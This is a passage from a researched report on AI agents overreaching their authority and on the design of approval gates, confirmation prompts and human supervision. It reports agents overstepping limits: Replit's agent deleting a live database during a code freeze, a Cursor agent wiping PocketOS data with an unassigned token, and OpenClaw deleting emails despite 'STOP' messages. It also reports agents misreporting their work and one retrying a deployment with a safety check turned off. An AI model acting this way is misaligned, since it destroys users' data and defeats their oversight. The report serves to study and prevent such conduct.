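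### Does stopping to ask explain the gap?

Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands's restraint to the way it controls its actions. But they switched off interactive confirmation in every product for the experiment, so permission prompts can't explain that restraint. The results could also have been affected by differences in the products' built-in instructions, their tools, and the time allowed per run, which was ten minutes for OpenHands and five for the others.

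The ranking doesn't hold for every kind of task either. In a repeat of the benchmark, OpenHands overreached in 20.0% of clean-up tasks and Claude Code in 8.0%, although there were only 25 of these tasks.

In a follow-up, *SNARE*, much the same group (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran the same four products with five models, 10,000 times in all, and the ranking reversed. OpenHands now had the worst average rate, 36.2%, compared with 11.2% to 16.1% for the others. With Sonnet 4.6, its rate was 42.8%, up from 1.1% in the first benchmark.

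A new scoring rule probably explains much of the reversal. In the follow-up, a run also counted as overreach if the agent left an extra file behind, such as a helper script, or removed one, even if the user would have accepted the change. The researchers also concentrated some runs on scenarios that had already produced overreach, and they added pressure to the prompts, such as "ASAP, demo in 5 minutes". One added line, "Feel free to clean up anything else", arguably authorises some of the deletions that counted as overreach.

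In a third comparison, the product made little difference. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on 286 tasks in each of three agent products. Average rates ranged from 18.1% to 19.7% across products and from 15.4% to 23.7% across models. Together, the three studies don't show that any one product is safest.

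Zhang and colleagues found better evidence that agents overreach less when they consult the user. The user in their study was simulated and refused any proposal that went out of bounds. Agents overreached in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing the task, compared with 21.6% of other runs. The difference remained after adjusting for the model, the product, the amount of reasoning and the type of work.

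This still doesn't prove that asking prevented overreach. The agents chose when to ask, and they may have asked more often in tasks where the limits were easier to see. The simulated user also answered every question and never got tired of them, so Zhang and colleagues want studies with real users before they call the effect causal. Agents still overreached in about one in seven of the runs where they asked something.

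### Can a written limit replace a gate?

If an agent doesn't know where to stop, the simplest remedy is to tell it. Qu and colleagues tested this in Claude Code with 76 scenarios, each in two versions. The two prompts were identical except that one included a section stating what the user consented to.

| Model in Claude Code | Overreach with the statement | Overreach without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
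| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Qu and colleagues saw this result mainly as a warning to benchmark designers. An agent that reads the limits in its prompt can match its actions to that wording, so the test no longer measures whether it can work out the limits for itself. For users, the same result is encouraging, because they want agents to follow written limits.

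The effect was much smaller in the full set of 500 scenarios, where the researchers also varied the wording, the files and the distractions. GLM-4.6 in Claude Code overreached in 14.4% of runs with no statement of scope and 11.8% with an explicit one, a difference that could easily be chance. Results from the smaller set were also less stable. When the researchers regenerated it, the rate for MiniMax-M2.7 without the statement fell from 21.1% to 6.6%.

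Written limits therefore seem to help in some situations, but agents don't reliably follow them. In one run, the prompt explicitly put some things out of scope, and the folder contained a file marked "do not delete". OpenHands, running GLM-4.6, removed the whole folder anyway, along with a database record that the company had to keep for compliance. The user also has to know what to forbid, and someone who had forgotten what was in `.env.old` would not have thought to protect it.

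An approval gate in the software still works when the model ignores an instruction. But it only helps if the person answering it rejects dangerous actions, and most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

### Three deletions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin had declared a code freeze. He had also told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The agent deleted the live database, which held data on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. In screenshots described by SFist (2025), the agent wrote that it had disregarded a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

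The freeze was an instruction to the agent, and nothing in the software enforced it. Dhaka Stream reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. The agent told Lemkin there was no way to undo the damage, but Masad said Replit had backups, and The Stack found that the product's documentation described how to roll back a database.

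The second deletion, on 24 April 2026, affected PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, founder Jer Crane blamed the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes. It found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

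The agent deleted PocketOS's production database using an access token it had come across. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that PocketOS hadn't realised the token allowed such deletions. Railway's system carried out the request without asking for confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed this set-up more than the model.

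PocketOS eventually got the data back. The Verge warns that some of the details come from the chatbot's own account, which may be unreliable. The agent may also have mistaken what it was deleting for something in staging, which would make the incident partly an honest mistake. Either way, the agent overreached by using a token that nobody had given it for the task.

The third case, from February 2026, involves Summer Yue, who works on AI safety as director of alignment at Meta. Yue asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to Fortune (2026), this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. The real inbox was much larger, and the agent started deleting emails.

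According to Yue, whom Willison quoted, the size of the inbox triggered compaction, which shortens the record of a long session so that it fits in the model's input, and the instruction to wait was lost. Yue then sent four messages in four minutes, from a question about what the agent was doing to "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept deleting emails until she ran to the computer it was running on. Reports differ on whether she lost the whole inbox or a large part of it.

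Yue had also tried to prevent this kind of behaviour by deleting all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. As in the Replit case, the only approval gate was an instruction that the model was supposed to follow. A setting in the email software that blocked deletions until Yue approved them would not have depended on that instruction staying in the model's context.

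Yue's case also suggests that longer runs carry a risk the benchmarks don't measure. Qu and colleagues gave their agents five or ten minutes, and Zhang and colleagues stopped theirs after five minutes or 35 steps. An agent that works for hours is more likely to go through compaction, and each compaction may drop a limit the user set at the start.

### Smaller cases at Anthropic

Incidents become public when somebody loses something important and writes about it. Anthropic also keeps an internal log, which includes less dramatic cases. One agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, and another attempted to change the structure of a live database. The company adapted several more to illustrate what auto mode should block:

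| The situation | What the agent did or tried to do | Why this went too far |
|---|---|---|
| It got an authentication error partway through a task | Searched settings files for other access tokens | The tokens might have been for different work |
| The user said "cancel my job" | Chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it | The job might have belonged to someone else |
| It needed to share a script for debugging | Prepared to post it on an outside website | The script might have been confidential |
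| A safety check failed before a deployment | Tried again with the check turned off | The deployment could have affected shared systems |

Most of these actions are sensible ways around an obstacle if the agent is right about what the user would allow. The agent's reasoning contains nothing hostile, so the actions are hard to spot from it. The search for other tokens that Anthropic described in March 2026 closely resembles what happened at PocketOS in April.

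### How common is overreach in ordinary work?

The benchmark rates don't estimate how often agents overreach in everyday use. Zhang and colleagues built their 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent had overreached, and each task put some pressure on the agent to overreach. They found overreach in 19.2% of 6,864 runs and wrote that a user who delegates five tasks can expect it in one of them, but that rate may not hold for tasks without such pressure. In 118 of the tasks, the pressure came from malicious text that an outsider had supposedly planted, and this report counts any resulting violation as an attack, not overreach.

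In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents went out of bounds more often under ordinary pressures, such as a permitted method that takes more steps, than under malicious ones (23.5% of runs versus 17.6%). Leaving out the attacks would therefore not necessarily lower the rate.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rates, from tests of 13 models on 648 tasks. The models that completed at least 90% of the tasks overreached in 43% to 61% of runs. Overreach was rarely necessary, since at least one run succeeded without it for 86% of the tasks analysed. But Cao and colleagues normally kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs had overreached, which partly explains the high rates. They also defined overreach strictly. In their example, an agent drafting a follow-up email overreaches when it looks up private customer records and searches a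 manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

In that study, weaker models overreached less, but often because they didn't get far enough in the task to do so. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest rate, 2.9%, but completed only 27% of the tasks. Among strong models, training seems to make a large difference to the most destructive behaviour. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's own testing, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a test of destructive actions in live systems 25.0% of the time, compared with 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for the later Mythos Preview.

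In its June 2026 report on Mythos 5, Anthropic said the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If so, reminding it of the rules would not always have helped.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported one of the few figures that don't come from benchmarks. It found one narrow category of serious violations, aimed at completing the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored. A long run can contain hundreds of outputs, so the share of runs affected could be much higher. The figure also excludes milder overreach.

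Milder overreach is also the kind users are least likely to notice or report. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, 36.6% of violations came from tasks where going out of bounds did no direct harm. In one example, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails to delete, and the agent deletes a few promotions itself. The user loses nothing important.

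## How do browser and desktop agents ask for confirmation, and do users notice errors?

Most of the agents discussed so far type commands and edit files. A computer-use agent works through the screen, as a person would, in a web browser or on a desktop. Anthropic started a beta programme for this in 2024, though Fortune (2026) reported in September that the idea was still not mainstream. In OpenAI's own tests, its agents nearly always asked before making a purchase, but in experiments people overlooked many errors, both when an agent asked them something and when it handed over finished work.

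### Why a click is hard to classify

The agent takes a screenshot, and a model that can interpret images picks one small action, such as clicking a spot or typing a word. The software performs the action, takes another screenshot, and repeats the process. Some agents read the code behind the page instead of a screenshot. Long tasks often take 30 steps and 10 to 30 minutes, according to *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026).

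Suppose the shop developer asks such an agent to reorder packaging from a supplier. The agent might click the same spot three times, first to open a menu, then to put 500 boxes in the basket, and finally to pay for them. A click specifies only a position on the screen, so its effect depends on the page. A shell command at least names the program it will run, even if the name can hide what the program does. An allow-rule for shell commands can let an agent run tests without letting it delete files, but a rule that allowed clicks would also allow purchases.

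A model has to interpret the page to decide whether a click needs approval, and the page may be misleading. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent asked to subscribe to a content creator. The page's wording made consent to personalised advertising look like a condition of subscribing. The agent took the consent to be necessary, so it ticked the box without asking the user.

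### How the agent hands control back

Agents return control to the user in several ways:

| Mechanism | When the agent stops | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Before a consequential action, such as a purchase or an important email | Reviews the page and says yes or no |
| Takeover | When it lacks a login or payment details, or when the user steps in | Operates the browser, then hands it back |
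| Supervised viewing | When the user leaves or becomes inactive during work on a sensitive site | Stays and watches |
| Action approval in Magentic-UI | When a separate evaluator flags an action as irreversible | Approves or rejects the action |

Confirmation in OpenAI's agents depends heavily on the model doing the task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company trains its models to follow a confirmation policy given to them as written instructions. OpenAI sets the rules for high-risk actions, and developers who build their own agents on the model can adjust a separate policy. Like Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw, OpenAI's policy is text that the model is supposed to follow. Even though the model is specifically trained to follow it, the policy can still fail if the model misreads the page.

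OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a form of supervised viewing called Watch Mode, which doesn't require the model to judge every click. It switches on when the agent works in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, and stays on for the rest of the run. The software pauses the agent if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. OpenAI said at launch that it might revisit the feature, but its help page still listed it for certain sites in June 2026.

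Watch Mode can check that somebody is there, but not that they are paying attention, which is hard to do throughout a long run. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, puts the new model's time at about 40 minutes per task in a simulation on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks. That is longer than the roughly half-hour limit Bainbridge gave for effective monitoring.

Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft, combines several of these controls. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of buying museum tickets. The user can edit the plan so that the agent prefers the museums' own websites, and can take over the browser if the agent gets stuck. The user must also approve the payment. A separate evaluator, called an action guard, decides what needs approval, so the agent doing the task doesn't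 have to recognise its own risky actions.

OpenAI has also added separate monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. ChatGPT may then pause the task and ask the user to review an action. Astra also asks more questions than earlier models when the answer could change the result. OpenAI's developer guide warns that it may therefore stop where a user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue.

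### How often the agent asks when it should

OpenAI has published what it calls confirmation recall, the share of relevant actions before which the agent correctly asks the user. Its figures have changed little in a year:

| Type of action | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial transaction | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| High-stakes message | 99.9% | 98% | 99% |
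| General confirmation | 91% | 94% | 93% |

The tests may have changed between the first column and the others, so differences of a point or two mean little. The gap between purchases and everything else is more informative. If a run includes ten actions that call for a general confirmation, and the agent has an independent 7% chance of failing to ask before each one, it will skip at least one confirmation in about half of such runs. The true share is probably lower, because OpenAI said in 2025 that its test counted many correct confirmations as failures.

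Recall also leaves out unnecessary requests. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, and its user would probably soon stop reading.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a more direct test of whether the confirmation policy prevents harm. The agents worked in realistic office applications, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions designed to cause trouble, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI tested the models with and without the policy.

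| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy cut the older model's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths. Astra caused far less harm to begin with, and its overall improvement is small enough that it may be due to chance. The policy seems to help less with private data than with purchases, possibly because a purchase has an obvious last step at which to ask, whereas an agent can reveal private information just by typing it into the wrong form.

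These figures describe OpenAI's agents, and the evidence on competitors is less direct. On a similar benchmark that OpenAI designed, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 caused unintended outcomes in 9.5% of cases, compared with 2.4% for Astra and 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran all the models in the same generic software without a confirmation policy, so the results compare the models rather than the products people use.

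Tang and colleagues tested older agents on 16 websites, each with one manipulative design. Anthropic's computer-use agent stopped to ask the user on four of the sites, and OpenAI's Operator, a predecessor of ChatGPT agent, did so on five. Four general-purpose models, including Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, ran in the Browser Use framework and never paused for confirmation. Google has since made a model specifically for operating computers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* lists transactions for the user among the model's intended uses, so developers who build on it have to decide when it should stop for confirmation.

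### Asking whether the work is right

An agent that asks a user to approve a purchase is asking about its next step, and may not ask whether it did the earlier steps correctly. Zhou and colleagues looked for confirmation of earlier steps in nine agent systems, which they accessed in July 2025, and called it "exceedingly rare". Most of the systems carried out the whole task alone. Some could pause and let the user take control, but only when they needed something like a password or payment details to continue.

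That finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's near-perfect scores, since ChatGPT agent was one of the systems in the survey. The results probably differ because OpenAI measured requests for permission, while Zhou and colleagues focused mainly on progress checks. They don't report how often each system paused or how many tasks reached a payment page, so their survey can't confirm or refute OpenAI's figures.

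The nine systems let users review the agent's past steps. Some listed every step with its screenshot, some played back the screenshots with the agent's activity shown inside them, and others offered only the playback. But users had to decide when to look. In a small study with three of these agents, six of eight participants said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take over. Zhou and colleagues then designed a schedule for these checks.

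The errors in that study show why an approval at the end may not be enough. One task was to book a hotel in New York for particular dates, and the agent often chose the wrong ones. A user asked to confirm the booking could catch the mistake if the request showed the dates and the user compared them with the original plan. In a grocery task, the agent reported adding items that were missing from the basket, so anyone who relied on its summary would have approved the wrong order.

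### Errors that never reach a gate

In February 2026, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 participants who worked at a large technology company and had some experience with AI agents. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could edit the plan, take over the browser, and approve or reject actions, but 16 of the 31 completed attempts still produced a wrong result.

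Ten of the 12 aquarium answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants realised this, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

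Action approval couldn't have caught the estimated price, because looking up prices and reporting a total involves no irreversible action. Nine of the 12 participants expected to use such an agent mainly for gathering information, so many of the errors they would encounter would never trigger an approval request.

The record of the run didn't reliably help either. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. The log listed three items in the basket, while the browser showed only two, and the participant believed the log. Another noticed that the agent was using an unofficial website for the aquarium prices but trusted it anyway. Nine participants found parts of the record too long or repetitive.

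When the action guard called participants back, several wanted to suggest an alternative but could only accept or reject the agent's proposal. Permission prompts for coding agents have a similar weakness.

### Three shorter summaries and a new display

In the second study, participants reviewed answers from finished runs and judged whether each one was correct. The researchers replaced the long record with three kinds of summary, but participants could still open the original. Eight of the participants had also taken part in the first study.

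| Summary | What it contained | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A written justification linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

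Each summary was tested on its own three tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference in scores. But the participants' explanations are consistent with the scores. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart can make a run look reasonable even if the agent misread one page, because the misreading doesn't change the order of the steps. The specification draws attention to choices the user might disagree with, such as the assumption about residency.

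The researchers then built a display that combined the checklist and assumptions with the full record, linking each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the new display for four answers and a display similar to the ordinary Magentic-UI record for the other four.

The results are given as Hedges' *g*, an effect size equal to the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

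| Measure | Ordinary record | New display | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when participants correctly identified an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7, when they missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Participants made two more correct judgements out of 48 with the new display than with the ordinary record, but neither seems to have come from catching an error. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. They also rejected two right answers with the ordinary record and none with the new display.

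The speed-up is uncertain because its 95% confidence interval includes zero, and it applies only to errors that people found. Across all answers, average time fell by just 12 seconds. The rise in misplaced confidence also needs to be replicated, because its interval barely excludes zero.

The researchers wrote the checklists by hand but deliberately followed the agent's account, so if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick beside it. These ticks may explain the extra confidence, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect. A display that an AI system generated from the same record could reproduce these mistakes and might add new ones.

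Participants probably checked more carefully than they would in everyday use. They knew that judging the answers was their task, and many repeated the agent's searches in their own browser. Several said they wouldn't make that effort at home for something unimportant. Even under these fairly favourable conditions, they missed nearly half the errors, although the time limit of about five minutes per answer may explain a few of the misses.

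### Supervision on manipulative websites

The agent's mistakes in these studies were accidental. Many real websites use dark patterns, which are designs that steer visitors into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box or a form that makes registration look compulsory. In the September 2025 study by Tang and colleagues, 22 people each completed eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on another eight, without knowing the study was about manipulation.

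Averaged across the 16 designs, participants avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising Operator. Tang and colleagues report that people were less likely to fall for it when supervising in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their detailed results show that four of those were ties. Participants did better in ten tasks and worse in two.

It is less clear how much the human supervisors contributed. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided the manipulation on 11 of the websites and stopped to ask on the other five. Supervised runs went well at least 91% of the time on the first 11, which may say more about Operator than about the people watching it. On the other five, where the agent left the decision to the user, participants did much worse:

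| Manipulative design | Avoided by people working alone | Avoided by people supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-ticked box | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Relevant information disguised or hidden | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Each percentage comes from only about ten to twelve people, so the drop in the last row could reflect one person's choice. The improvement in the other rows suggests that stopping helped, though it still left half or more of the participants exposed to three of the five designs.

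The participants also watched recordings of Operator, so they couldn't take over the browser or correct the agent. They could pause the video, let it play to show approval, or skip the task if they disagreed. They often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. This avoided some manipulations that nobody had identified, but left the task unfinished.

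When supervising the agent, people tended to follow its choice and ignore the rest of the page. One participant said of the products on offer, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of those they did alone. The difference is small, and there may have been less to notice when Operator avoided the trick.

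The display made the agent harder to monitor. It showed the agent's plan in one panel and the browser in another. Eight people said they switched between the two and often missed actions as the screen changed. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product but couldn't tell whether it had.

Participants almost always examined the agent's action when it asked them to confirm, so inattention to the request doesn't seem to explain all their mistakes. Someone who stops to read a page can still miss information that its designer has hidden. Tang and colleagues recommend that a confirmation request show which parts of the page the agent inspected, what alternatives it considered and which suspicious features it found. They didn't test such a request. In the office-assistant experiment by Hossain and colleagues, however, people approved fewer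 unsafe requests when the prompt supplied the missing facts.

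## Where in a run should approval gates sit?

Even a well-designed confirmation request is little use if it comes too late. Once the packaging supplier has charged the shop's card, a clear summary of the order only helps the developer see what went wrong. But if the agent asks before every click, the developer might as well place the order by hand. Gates have different purposes, which often require stops at different points in the run. An early check saves the agent from redoing work, and a gate just before the payment prevents a loss that redoing the work can't repair.

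### Spacing the checks to save time

Zhou and colleagues watched eight people check agents' work in 40 task attempts, and most of them followed the same process. They first checked whether the final result was right. If it wasn't, they went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They then told the agent what to do differently and waited while it redid the work from that step onwards.

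With fewer checks, the agent interrupts the user less often, but each mistake takes longer to find and leaves more work to redo. Zhou and colleagues built a model to find the schedule of checks with the lowest expected user time. In the model, the agent gets step *m* right with probability *p*(*m*) if every earlier step was right. After a mistake, all later work counts as wrong until somebody finds and fixes the mistake.

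Suppose the user has verified the work up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The chances of finding everything right, or of the first mistake being at step *m*, are:

*P*(all right) = *p*(*i* + 1) × … × *p*(*j*)

*P*(first mistake at *m*) = *p*(*i* + 1) × … × *p*(*m* − 1) × (1 − *p*(*m*))

Let *C* be the time it takes to confirm a result, *D* the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, and *R* the time to redo one step. (The full model lets these times vary from step to step.) The expected time from step *i* to the end of the task is then:

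*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P*(all right) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first mistake at *m*) × [*D* × (*m* − *i*) + *R* × (*j* − *m* + 1) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

The sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. *V*(*i*) is the lowest value of *T*(*i*, *j*) over all choices of *j*, so it is the time still needed if the user picks the best next check.

The user spends time on the check whether or not the work is right. If it is right, the run continues from step *j*. If it is wrong, the user inspects each step up to the first mistake, the agent redoes everything from there to step *j*, and the process resumes from the last step known to be right. The formula leaves out the time spent explaining the correction, because the user has to correct every mistake no matter when it is found.

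A program finds the best schedule of checks by working backwards. A check always follows the last step, and the remaining time is zero once the work passes it. The program finds the best schedule from the second-to-last step onward, uses that result for the step before, and repeats this until it reaches the first step.

The end of a five-step example from the paper is short enough to work by hand. The user has verified step 3, the agent gets each of the two remaining steps right 85% of the time, and confirming, inspecting and redoing each cost one unit. From step 4, the only option is to check after step 5:

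*V*(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + *V*(4))

The check takes one unit. There is a 15% chance that the step has failed, which adds one unit to inspect it and one to redo it. The second attempt then needs the same check and has the same chance of failing. Solving for *V*(4) gives 1.3 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.53 units.

From step 3, the user could wait and check only after step 5. A mistake at step 4 (a 15% chance) would then cost one inspection and two redone steps. A first mistake at step 5 (0.85 × 0.15, or 12.75%) would cost two inspections and one redone step:

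*T*(3, 5) = 1 + 0.15 × (3 + *T*(3, 5)) + 0.1275 × (3 + 1.53) ≈ 2.39

The alternative is to check after step 4 and again after step 5:

*T*(3, 4) = 1 + 0.85 × 1.53 + 0.15 × (2 + *T*(3, 4)) ≈ 3.06

Both lines assume that the user keeps to the same schedule after a mistake. The extra check takes about two thirds of a unit more time than it saves. With the other numbers unchanged, it would save time overall only if the agent's success rate per step were below about 62%, or if redoing a step took nearly five times as long as a check.

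The same factors affect where checks go in longer tasks. In a simulated 16-step task, the model placed a check after nearly every step when the agent got at most 70% of steps right. The number of checks dropped quickly above 80%, and at 99% only the final one remained. When four steps in the middle were much less reliable than the rest, the checks clustered around them.

### The schedule with real users

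Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community. The agents were simulated so that they worked at the same speed and made the same mistakes for everyone. Participants supervised the agents as they filled a shopping cart (8 steps), edited an image (12 steps) and cooked in the video game Overcooked (16 steps). Everyone did each kind of task once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end.

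Average task time fell from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.54%. The saving depended heavily on where the agent went wrong:

| Runs compared | Change in task time with intermediate checks |
|---|---|
| Shopping | −17.4% |
| Image editing | −7.5% |
| Overcooked | −15.6% |
| Mistake early in the run | About −29% |
| Mistake in the middle | About −2% |
| Mistake late in the run | +4.5% |

Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred a single check at the end. Each check also took 38% less time on average, since people had to think only about the most recent steps. The shop developer had the same advantage when the agent stopped after every task.

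The extra checks would probably save less time in ordinary use, because every run in the comparison contained a mistake. Each participant also did one flawless run, which was left out of the comparison, so that they wouldn't expect a mistake every time. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have no mistake, and in those the extra checks only add time.

The exact positions of the checks may not matter much either. In computer simulations, the best schedules with randomly placed checks had about as many checks as the researchers' schedule and were only slightly slower. So a product could probably get most of the benefit from a rough idea of how often to stop.

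### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that a person who looks at a mistake will see it, so it has no term for an error that the user checks and approves. But in five of the 40 attempts that Zhou and colleagues watched at the start, people failed to identify a mistake. Two were hotel bookings where it was debatable what counted as wrong. In the other three, people could tell that something had gone wrong in the game but couldn't find where.

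A missed mistake could also distort the schedule. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with success rates from published tests and updating them as the product records successes and failures. Suppose the product starts with the equivalent of nine successes and one failure, a rate of 90%. If the user catches the next mistake, the estimate drops to 9 out of 11, or 82%. If the user misses it, the product records a success and the estimate rises to 10 out of 11, or 91%. An inattentive user would therefore get fewer checks over time.

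The other limitation is that the model minimises time without accounting for harm, so it treats a wrong payment as just another step to redo. At a 99% success rate per step, the fastest schedule has no check until the end, even though about 15% of 16-step runs contain a mistake. If the fifth step sends money to the wrong supplier, the check comes eleven steps later.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this. They propose including money and risk in the cost of redoing a step, and they want future work to explore mandatory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however accurate the system seems. Some participants already wanted something similar. One preferred more checks on a trip plan than on a grocery order. But people's sense of difficulty was a poor guide to where the agent would fail. Many considered the shopping task trivial, yet the agent often got it wrong.

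### When is an action worth stopping for?

A simple rule can bring harm into the decision. Without a gate, the expected loss from an action is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the loss that nobody can undo afterwards. A gate prevents that loss only if the reviewer notices the problem. The agent should therefore stop if:

*chance the action is wrong* × *loss that cannot be undone* × *chance the reviewer notices* > *cost of stopping*

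Suppose deploying the shop's new version has a 1% chance of causing $10,000 of permanent losses, which is an expected loss of $100. The gate is worth $13.60 if the reviewer notices 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's paid testers did, and $80 if the reviewer notices 80%.

The table applies the rule to other actions in the same run. All the probabilities and dollar amounts are invented for illustration.

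| Action | Chance it is wrong | Loss that cannot be undone | Value of a gate at 13.6% detection | Value of a gate at 80% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 1% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Edit the rounding rule on the developer's computer | 10% | $5 | $0.07 | $0.40 |
| Email all customers about refunds | 2% | $3,000 | $8.16 | $48 |
| Deploy the new version | 1% | $10,000 | $13.60 | $80 |

If each stop costs $10, an inattentive reviewer is worth consulting only about the deployment, while an attentive one should see the email too. The edit is the action most likely to be wrong, but it doesn't justify a gate in either case because the developer can reverse it. (It may still justify a check to save time, which is the question that Zhou and colleagues' model addresses.)

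Stopping for approval has drawbacks beyond the time spent reading. At $60 an hour, a reviewer's 33-second decision costs 55 cents, but the agent may have to wait an hour if the developer is at lunch. Reviewers also refuse some harmless actions. And if attention declines with each prompt, an unnecessary gate early in the run makes a valuable one less effective later. If the earlier prompts lowered detection at the deployment from 80% to 70%, they would add $10 to expected losses, even if each took only a second to answer.

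Under this rule, a better prompt could also make a gate more valuable. In the office-assistant experiment, the most informative prompt raised the share of unsafe requests people stopped from 45% to about 76%. At those rates, it would raise the value of the deployment gate from $45 to $76 and add about 17 seconds of reading.

Sometimes reducing the potential damage is better than adding a gate. A separate, tested backup would have made the deletion at PocketOS far less damaging, whether or not anyone was paying attention. The same command can be reversible at one company and disastrous at another, so a list of dangerous commands isn't enough to decide where gates belong.

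These numbers are hardest to estimate for rare and severe losses, where they matter most. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 million has an expected loss of $100, the same as the deployment, but few companies could tell that chance from 1 in 1,000, which would raise the expected loss to $1,000. The formula also doesn't account for how much worse a loss is when it bankrupts a small company. For such losses, it makes sense to use fixed categories of action, instead of estimates, to decide what needs approval.

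### Sorting actions by reversibility and impact

Huang and Zhou (a different Zhou) describe such a scheme in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026). Their "Approval Gate" puts each proposed action through three tests in order. Deny rules block dangerous actions, whatever anyone has allowed elsewhere. Allow rules let low-risk actions go ahead without a prompt. Everything else goes to a person. The designer bases the rules on whether someone could undo the action and how much damage it would do if it were wrong.

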